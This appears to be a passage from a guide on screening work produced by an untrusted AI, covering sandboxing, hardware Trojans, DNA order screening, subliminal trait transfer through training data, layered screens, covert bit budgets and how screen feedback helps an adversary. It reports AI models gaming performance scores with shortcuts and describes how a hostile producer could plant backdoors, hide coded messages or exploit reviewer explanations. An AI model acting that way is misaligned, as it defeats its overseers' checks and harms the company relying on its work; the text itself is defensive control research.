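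The parser's dependencies need the same care. Pinning a dependency means fixing its exact version, preferably with a hash of the file. If someone replaces the file under the same version number, the hash no longer matches and the build stops. The libraries that those dependencies use have to be pinned too. A company that had pinned an earlier version of Microsoft's agent framework would not have automatically installed the two versions that stole access keys.

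Pinning doesn't make a bad version safe, and it keeps out security fixes. The company should review each update before changing the pin, and build from its own stored copies on a computer with no network connection.

### Limiting what a missed flaw can do

The parser may still have a backdoor after all these tests. In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) concluded from Thompson's lecture that companies should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. A library normally has every permission of the program that loads it, so a parser used in a dozen products could have access to customers' files and the internet.

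The parser needs very little of this. The company can run it as a separate process that receives one document and returns data in a fixed format. The operating system can stop it from opening other files, using the network or starting programs, and can cap its memory and running time. An attacker who triggers the backdoor can then falsify the data from that document or make the parser fail. If each document gets a fresh process, the attacker can't use one document to tamper with the next. The products still have to treat the returned data as untrusted, since a false date or an oversized number could exploit a flaw elsewhere.

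The company should set these limits outside the producer's code and check that they work, for example by running a test program that tries to open a forbidden file. In XZ Utils, a stray full stop switched off a protection of this kind without stopping the build. Running the parser separately also makes it slower, and engineers have to adapt each product to use it.

Finally, the company can monitor the parser. During testing, it records which system calls the parser makes, how much memory it uses and how long it takes. In daily use, the company stops the parser if it does something not seen in testing. Rare but harmless documents will cause false alarms. If the products read ten million documents a day and one in 100,000 makes the parser do something new, there will be 100 alarms a day, too many to investigate by hand for long. Once someone has checked that a case is harmless, testers can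 add it to the record to reduce the number of alarms.

The monitor should save every document that causes an alarm. A hash can hide a backdoor's trigger from every test before release, but the attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. Investigators can then run the saved document again to see what it does.

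## Screening designs, data sets and plans

The company can check the parser against something the producer didn't write, such as its own specification or a second parser. Chip designs, biological sequences, training data and plans also need an independent reference, which is often harder to find. If the producer also supplies the reference, both can contain the same payload, and comparing them won't reveal it.

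### Chip designs

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. For example, it could give an ordinary program full control of the computer after the chip runs a certain series of instructions. Engineers can't patch it once the factory has made the chip.

Engineers first describe a chip's intended behavior in a language that resembles a programming language. Software turns the description into a netlist, which lists thousands or millions of small standard circuits, called cells, and the connections between them. Other software arranges the cells into a layout, which the factory uses to make the chip. An attacker could add a Trojan at any of these steps.

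Engineers can check the factory's work by comparing a chip with a golden chip, one they know has no malicious changes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes two ways to do this. Engineers can measure the signals that both chips emit as they run, or strip the chip layer by layer and compare electron-microscope images. Stripping destroys the chip, so they can inspect only a sample this way.

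Inspectors without a golden chip can compare the images with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, after swapping a few cells in each design. They missed some of the swaps, but only on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes one of the researchers as hoping that machine learning would catch these too.

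Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with better software that compared the positions of vias, the tiny connections between a chip's layers. Their method found every swapped cell and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. However, the original team had chosen its swaps at random, and an attacker would choose more carefully. On all four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that look the same in the images but do different things. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The researchers used such a pair to design a processor backdoor that would not show up in the images. Chip designers can avoid these cells without making the chip much larger or slower, provided somebody checks the cell library first.

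Both studies assume that the finished design is benign, but the company can't assume that if the producer drew it. A chip that perfectly matches a malicious layout contains the Trojan, and so does any "golden" chip made from that layout. Comparing images is still useful for checking the factory. If the producer only arranges the cells, the company can also use software to compare the layout with its own trusted netlist before sending it to the factory.

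If the producer also designed the logic, the company needs its own description of what the circuit should do. This can be a simple, slow circuit that nobody intends to build. An equivalence checker connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes this gate output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits agree on every input.

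Circuits with memory are harder to check because a Trojan can stay inactive at first. If one activates after 2⁴⁸ clock cycles, a chip running at a billion cycles a second would trigger it in about three days, but a simulation running at 1,000 cycles a second would take about 9,000 years. The solver therefore has to account for every state the circuit could reach, which is often impractical for a whole processor.

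Engineers can also analyse the logic without a reference circuit, for example by looking for wires that never change during tests. This check would flag the wire carrying the highest digit of the Trojan's counter, but also many wires that handle rare errors, and somebody has to examine them all. Other detectors learn from examples, and *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) cites some based on graph networks and pre-trained language models. Like the detectors of coded text, they may miss a Trojan that doesn't resemble their training examples.

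### Biological sequences

Biologists write a DNA sequence as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a supplier can make the molecule from the string. A payload in the string could attack a computer that reads it, or the molecule itself could be dangerous.

Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, took control of a computer using an exploit encoded in synthetic DNA. A sequencing machine turned the DNA back into data, and the exploit took effect when a program processed that data. Offord, in *Researchers Hijack a Computer Using DNA Malware*, notes that the researchers had deliberately weakened the system, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary laboratories were open to this attack. But the researchers also examined real analysis programs, and the University of Washington's *dna sequencing security* reports that these failed to follow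 good security practice.

A laboratory can isolate the program that reads the letters, as the company isolates its parser, so it doesn't have to recognise the exploit among the letters.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders to keep dangerous molecules from being made. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most suppliers compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. The databases are an independent reference because the producer has no control over them.

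The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent several tool developers a test set of nucleic acid sequences without telling them which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Some disagreements arose because the tools used different definitions of a sequence of concern.

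These results are for a baseline test, and AI-designed sequences can be harder to recognise. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that screening tools couldn't reliably detect proteins of concern that AI had redesigned. The researchers worked with the tools' developers on patches, and the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. Nobody had made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked.

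A database search also can't show that a sequence is safe if the database contains nothing like it. A company that orders a molecule designed by an AI therefore needs biologists to establish independently what the molecule is for and what it might do.

The United States issued a new screening policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with a tool that NIST has verified. NIST will keep the list of sequences of concern and test the tools with simulated attacks. Laboratory machines that print DNA may run a job only if a verified tool has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

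The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't cover privately funded buyers, as the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Such a buyer would have to choose a supplier that screens everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that US rules on market access could spread screening further.

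### Training data

Suppose the company asks the producer for 100,000 example documents to train a smaller model that sorts its customers' mail. The producer could plant examples that teach the smaller model a backdoor, or pass on a trait through examples that contain nothing visibly wrong.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. The original experiment, which Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, went like this:

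1. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls.
2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained a "student" on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, and nobody told it about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

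The student often chose owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model. But the preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same base model can match those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also gives it the love of owls. In a different model, that direction does much less to reproduce the numbers.

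More dangerous traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

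Both of those students learned from the lists and from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. The company would keep the producer's probabilities inside the isolated computer, so these rates probably overstate its risk. But the French backdoor also passed through plain lists when a student trained on 4.5 million of them. Training on only 11,000 ordinary answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters, a skill rather than a preference, from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

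To confirm that the teacher's answers had caused such gains, Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on an unmodified model's answers to the same prompts. That student's accuracy didn't improve. The company could run a similar comparison, using data from a trusted source as the reference.

A comparison like this can falsely reassure a company that trains its test model differently from the real one. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when it was trained with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had concluded that LoRA causes the effect, but Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer without LoRA by using 500,000 lists. The result also depends on the test questions, since many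 of their students didn't name the animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in everyday answers.

The simplest defence is to use the producer's data only to train models with a different base, which rules out training the producer's successor on it. But Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, that can cross between models. A teacher model answers ordinary questions while favouring, say, the United Kingdom. An AI judge that knows about the preference removes any answer with even a subtle sign of it, but a model trained on the remaining answers can still pick it up. Later work found that faint traces of the preference remain in the text, and that people and AI models can often spot them. So the company should use a different base and also read the data.

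The company shouldn't let the producer choose the data either. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model with a preference scores pairs of existing answers without writing any itself. Training another model on the highest-scoring pairs can pass the preference on.

All these comparisons work better if the company knows which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They train copies of the same base model on data sets that one teacher wrote for several tasks, and record how each copy's weights change. A trait should push the weights about equally far in every copy, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task.

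Suppose three copies move 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in the direction of a trait, and 2, 8 and 8 units in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 unit for the trait and 6 for the skill. The method divides each average by the variance of the three values, which gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the trait stands out. Engineers can exaggerate the change in that direction to see what it does, then remove it. In tests with animal preferences, removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

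The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. The calculation also needs several data sets, and a hostile producer could put a trait only in the one it expects the company to use. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait passed on so unevenly is mostly harmless because models won't reliably inherit it. That is less reassuring if the company trains its model on the data set that contains the trait.

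### Plans and advice

A plan can do harm even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the company asks the producer how to move its twelve products to the new parser. The producer's plan sends all documents through one shared server and, to save storage, deletes each original once the parser has extracted its data. Both steps look sensible, but the plan leaves out that the company has to keep originals for seven years and that a server failure would stop all twelve products.

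The screener can't find such a payload by checking the plan's claims one by one. Before anyone reads the plan, the people responsible for the products should list what it must preserve, including legal duties and the ability to undo changes. If they read the plan first, they are likely to check only what it covers.

The company can then simulate the plan with its own model of its systems, using traffic figures from its own records. If each product sends 100 documents a second and the server can handle 1,000, the simulation will show an overload when the eleventh product moves. It won't reveal the duty to keep originals unless the model includes that rule. The producer shouldn't supply the model or the figures, because it could leave the same things out of them.

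Comparing the plan with a second one can reveal an omission that nobody thought to simulate. The company gives the same goal to another planner, preferably a person who knows the business, without showing them the first plan. If the first plan deletes the originals and the second keeps them, the engineers have a reason to ask why. Agreement between the plans is weaker evidence, because both planners may have overlooked the same rule.

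Staged execution means carrying out the plan on a small scale first and watching what happens. The company could move one product, keep the old parser running beside the new one, and decide in advance what would make it stop the move. This can reveal problems that appear in neither the simulation nor the second plan, but a small trial, like a small set of tests, easily misses rare problems.

Some harm appears only at full scale or much later. The server would handle the first ten products, and people might not miss the originals until an auditor asked for one. The company should therefore save the steps it can't undo for last, and not treat a successful trial as enough reason to take them. Here it could keep the originals and pay for the storage.

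## Combining the screens into a decision to release

No single screen is good enough to justify installing the parser in a dozen products, so the company has to combine several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, called defence in depth, as having enough protections to stay safe even if some fail. It works only if the same payload doesn't get past every screen.

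### The order of the steps

For the parser, the company could take seven steps:

1. **Restrict the format.** The company writes the specification and the build script. The producer submits source code in one memory-safe language, using only approved libraries.
2. **Put it in canonical form.** A trusted program reprints the code, and somebody the company trusts adds new names and comments. A trusted model rewrites the manual.
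3. **Scan.** Programs look for forbidden characters, unexplained constants and known kinds of bug.
4. **Review.** People and AI models read the code, knowing that it may contain a planted flaw.
5. **Prove or test.** The company demands proofs of whatever it can specify precisely and tests the rest.
6. **Rebuild.** Two teams build the program separately from the same source code and compare the files.
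7. **Release with minimal permissions.** The parser runs in its own process, with no access to the network or to other files.

Any step that changes the parser has to come before the checks, because the checks must hold for the version that engineers install. A screener might search a file name for "../", which can lead a program out of its own folder, and find nothing. If a later step converts unusual characters to ordinary ones, it may turn two wide full stops into dots and create "../" after the check. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers this mistake.

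The company can enforce the order by recording a hash of the code after step 2 and filing every later result under that hash. If a reviewer finds a bug and somebody fixes it, the hash changes and the parser goes back to step 2. The automatic checks can run again overnight, but a person also has to reread whatever the fix could affect. Building the program also changes it, so the company should repeat its tests on the finished executable.

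The scan should also cover the producer's original submission, because converting it to canonical form removes invisible characters before they can do harm but also removes the evidence that the producer put them there.

For the last step, a relevant guideline is *The Rule Of 2* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It allows code to have at most two of three features: it handles untrusted input, it is written in a language that allows memory errors, or it runs with high privileges. A parser for strangers' documents always handles untrusted input. The guideline would allow such a parser to have high privileges if it were written in a memory-safe language, because the guideline mainly addresses accidental memory errors. But a hostile author can write a backdoor in any language, so the company should require a memory-safe language and also keep the parser's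 privileges low.

### How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose two screens each catch 90% of flawed parsers. The second matters only for the 10% that the first misses. If it catches 90% of those, 1% get past both. If it catches only half of them, because both screens tend to miss the same kinds of flaw, 5% get past both. The company therefore needs to know what share of the first screen's misses the second one catches, and it can't work that out from the second screen's overall catch rate.

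Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two screens miss the same actions. The screens examined actions that AI agents proposed, such as commands to delete a database, and should have blocked 560 of them. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. On the same assumption, two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together. They missed 5.2%, so the second judge caught only about half of what the first let through.

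Pairing judges from different vendors helped little, at least where Yang had reliable records of which models had answered. Improving one screen may not improve the combination either. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The 1.3% figure doesn't estimate how often a hostile producer would succeed, because nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the screens. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and the rules missed 53% of cases in a field they weren't written for.

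One kind of screen can also catch flaws that another kind misses. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved properties of it. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates encryption keys. Every required proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, but the program failed when it exchanged encrypted data with independently written software.

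False alarms add up as well. According to the formula in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), the chance that at least one of several independent screens flags a clean artefact is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

where each *f* is one screen's false-positive rate. Six screens with rates of 5% would flag 26% of clean artefacts. The company could reduce this by rejecting an artefact only when two screens agree. With two independent screens that each catch 90% and flag 5% of clean artefacts, false alarms would fall from 9.75% to 0.25%, but misses would rise from 1% to 19%. For a parser that strangers can attack, it makes more sense to let any flag stop the release until somebody has investigated it.

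### What the producer learns from verdicts

Each acceptance or rejection gives the producer information about the screens. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that the *k*th submission can use at least *k* − 1 bits of information about the results of earlier submissions.

How much this weakens a screen depends on the form of the feedback. Suppose the company has a secret set of random tests, and any given flawed parser has a one-in-a-million chance of passing them. A producer that submits up to ten flawed parsers, and is told only "rejected" after each failure, has at most a ten-in-a-million chance of getting one through. Every failure brings the same reply, so the producer could have written all ten in advance.

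Suppose the company instead reports ten separate pass-or-fail results on parts of the tests. The producer can prepare a different parser for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of results. The chance that at least one of these would pass could be as high as 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With 20 results, this upper limit exceeds 100%, so the tests no longer guarantee anything.

A written explanation can reveal far more than a few bits. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time when the AI reviewer explained its decisions in full and 11.9% when it gave only a verdict. Each of the 33 cases that had succeeded with full explanations was caught by at least one of the five defences they tested.

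Feedback can distort results even if the producer has no hostile aim. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three AI models speed up programs for graphics chips and showed them their scores after each round. Of the 53 programs that got faster in the measured settings, 16 did not get faster in a setting whose results the models had never seen. One ran eight times as fast as the original in the measured settings but 10% slower in the new one, because the model had written a shortcut just for the measured settings. Two of the 16 failed only because the hardware was already at its limit.

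The company can protect its tests by changing them. In a simulation in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker who saw exact scores from a reused test set exploited them in all 20 runs. The attacker never succeeded when the auditor drew a fresh sample each time or rounded the scores. The company can also limit how many answers it gives. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a checker that uses up part of a fixed budget each time it reveals that a result doesn't hold up on hidden data, and stops answering when the budget runs out.

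An honest producer needs some feedback to fix its bugs, so the company could give it a public set of tests to run without limit. The producer could make at most three submissions to the secret tests and the reviewers, and would get back only a verdict each time. If the secret tests or the reviewers found a bug, the company's own engineers would fix it. The company should also keep its reviewers' notes out of the training data for later versions of the producer.

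### Limits on total output

The bits that get past each screen also add up, so the company can limit the total across everything the producer releases. Suppose the parser has 5,000 lines in canonical form, with one free choice in every ten lines, so it can carry 500 bits. If the rewritten manual is 50 kilobytes long, it can carry another 150 bits at the 3 bits per kilobyte that got through paraphrasing in 2023, for a total of 650.

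Those 650 bits are more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key, so a budget can't protect a key that the producer has seen. The company would have to keep the key away from the producer, or replace it before the release. Copying out a ten-megabyte customer list would take more than 120,000 such releases, but a single release could carry 81 bytes, enough for one customer's name and address. The budget has to cover every copy of the producer that has seen the secret, because several copies could each send a part.

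The company can also keep a running check for coded messages. If it checks the number of flags after every output and acts the first time that number seems unusual, it will eventually act against a clean producer. An anytime-valid test limits this risk, and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies the idea to stolen model weights. For example, a detector might flag 1% of outputs from a clean producer, but 5.8% if the producer hid messages in a tenth of its outputs. The company starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.8 after each flagged output, and multiplies it by about 0.95 after each unflagged one. If the producer is clean, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the producer hides messages at the assumed rate, the score reaches 100 after about a hundred outputs on average. The guarantee for a clean producer depends on the detector's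 1% flag rate being right for that producer.

### Reviewing only a sample

If the producer makes hundreds of artefacts, the company may not be able to review each one fully. It could review a random 10%, choosing them only after the producer has submitted its work. If reviewers catch 80% of the payloads they examine, each payload has an 8% chance of discovery. A producer that hides a payload in each of 20 artefacts then has an 81% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.92²⁰). If it keeps hiding payloads until it is caught, an average of 11.5 are released first.

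That may be tolerable if each artefact can leak only a few bits. It isn't for the parser, because one backdoor is enough.

### What to do after a find

The company should decide in advance how it will respond to a flaw, because a deadline makes it tempting to fix the problem and carry on. When someone finds a flaw, the company should stop all releases from the producer, save the original submission and the logs, confirm on an isolated computer that the flaw is real, and avoid telling the producer about it.

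The company's response depends on how easily an honest mistake could explain the flaw. The off-by-one length check could be a mistake, so engineers can fix it, send the parser back to step 2 and record the find. If exploitable flaws turn out to be much more common in this producer's code than in comparable code by trusted authors, mistakes become a poor explanation. A backdoor whose trigger is protected by a hash is almost certainly deliberate, so the company should stop using the producer, withdraw the library and search everything else the producer has made. If it finds a coded message, it should also replace any keys the producer had seen.

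Two reviewers working separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first finds six and the second finds five, including three of the first reviewer's six. The second reviewer found half of those six, so perhaps her five are half of all the flaws, for a total of ten. Together they have found eight, leaving about two. The number left is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other too.

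### Tracing a flaw to the training data

If the company trained the producer further on its own collection of code, somebody may have poisoned that collection. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which starts from one piece of bad code and looks for the training examples that taught the model to write it. An AI model first describes the unsafe behaviour, ignoring details such as variable names. A search then picks the 500 most similar training examples, and the AI model judges whether each one has the same behaviour.

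In most tests, attackers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and after the researchers removed the files it identified, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The researchers report a false-positive rate of 0.00, but in one case that meant 40 clean files were flagged, twice the number of poisoned ones. Someone would have to read every flagged file to find the ones an attacker planted. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the unsafe patterns in the test are common in ordinary code, so the false-positive rate means little unless the clean files included such code.

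A trace that finds nothing doesn't clear the producer, because tracing helps only when the company has the training data and the flaw came from it. Gao and colleagues assume that the model was clean before the last stage of training and that users report bad code honestly. Their tool can't find the cause if an attacker edited the model's weights or poisoned the web text it first learned from, or if the producer planted the flaw for reasons of its own.

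### When screening costs more than the work

The company should compare the cost of a screened parser with the cost of having trusted engineers write one. Both need a specification and tests, so only the differences matter. The hours in this example are invented:

| Work | Written by the producer | Written by trusted engineers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specification | 60 | 60 |
| Writing the parser | 5 | 300 |
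| Canonical form, new names and comments | 40 | 0 |
| Review | 100 | 30 |
| Testing | 60 | 40 |
| Rebuilding | 15 | 5 |
| Running it with minimal permissions | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **320** | **475** |

The producer saves 155 hours, or $15,500 at $100 an hour. If a backdoor would cost the company $50 million, using the producer is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a one in 3,200 chance that a backdoor gets through. No screening experiment comes close to establishing a rate that low for a hostile author. If the parser will read only the company's own files, and a backdoor could do at most $100,000 of damage, the limit rises to about one in six.

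Review adds the most work, and automated tests may not reduce that work much. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated tests.

Machine-checked proof may change the comparison more. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that formal verification has traditionally multiplied the cost of development, but argues that it is now worthwhile where AI produces work quickly and cheaply but makes mistakes. In Philipp's project, one encryption program took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. This is a single comparison, and the proofs showed only that the program had no run-time errors. Checking the specification for gaps that a hostile author could exploit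 would take additional time.

Screening is most worthwhile when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If the producer reports a bug in the company's existing software, for example, an engineer can reproduce it and write the fix himself. Similarly, a simple program can check a formal proof, or check a delivery schedule against the company's rules.

Screening an untrusted AI's work usually takes more effort than producing the work by trusted means when the task is small or when checking the answer means doing the task again. An engineer can write a 20-line build script faster than he can rule out every trick in one. A lawyer who has to research every point in a piece of legal advice and look for omissions may as well write the advice himself. Encryption keys should come from a trusted random-number generator, which takes almost no effort to use. A weaker model that the company trusts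 can write many routine texts, such as a parser's manual, leaving the untrusted AI only the parts that the weaker model can't do.
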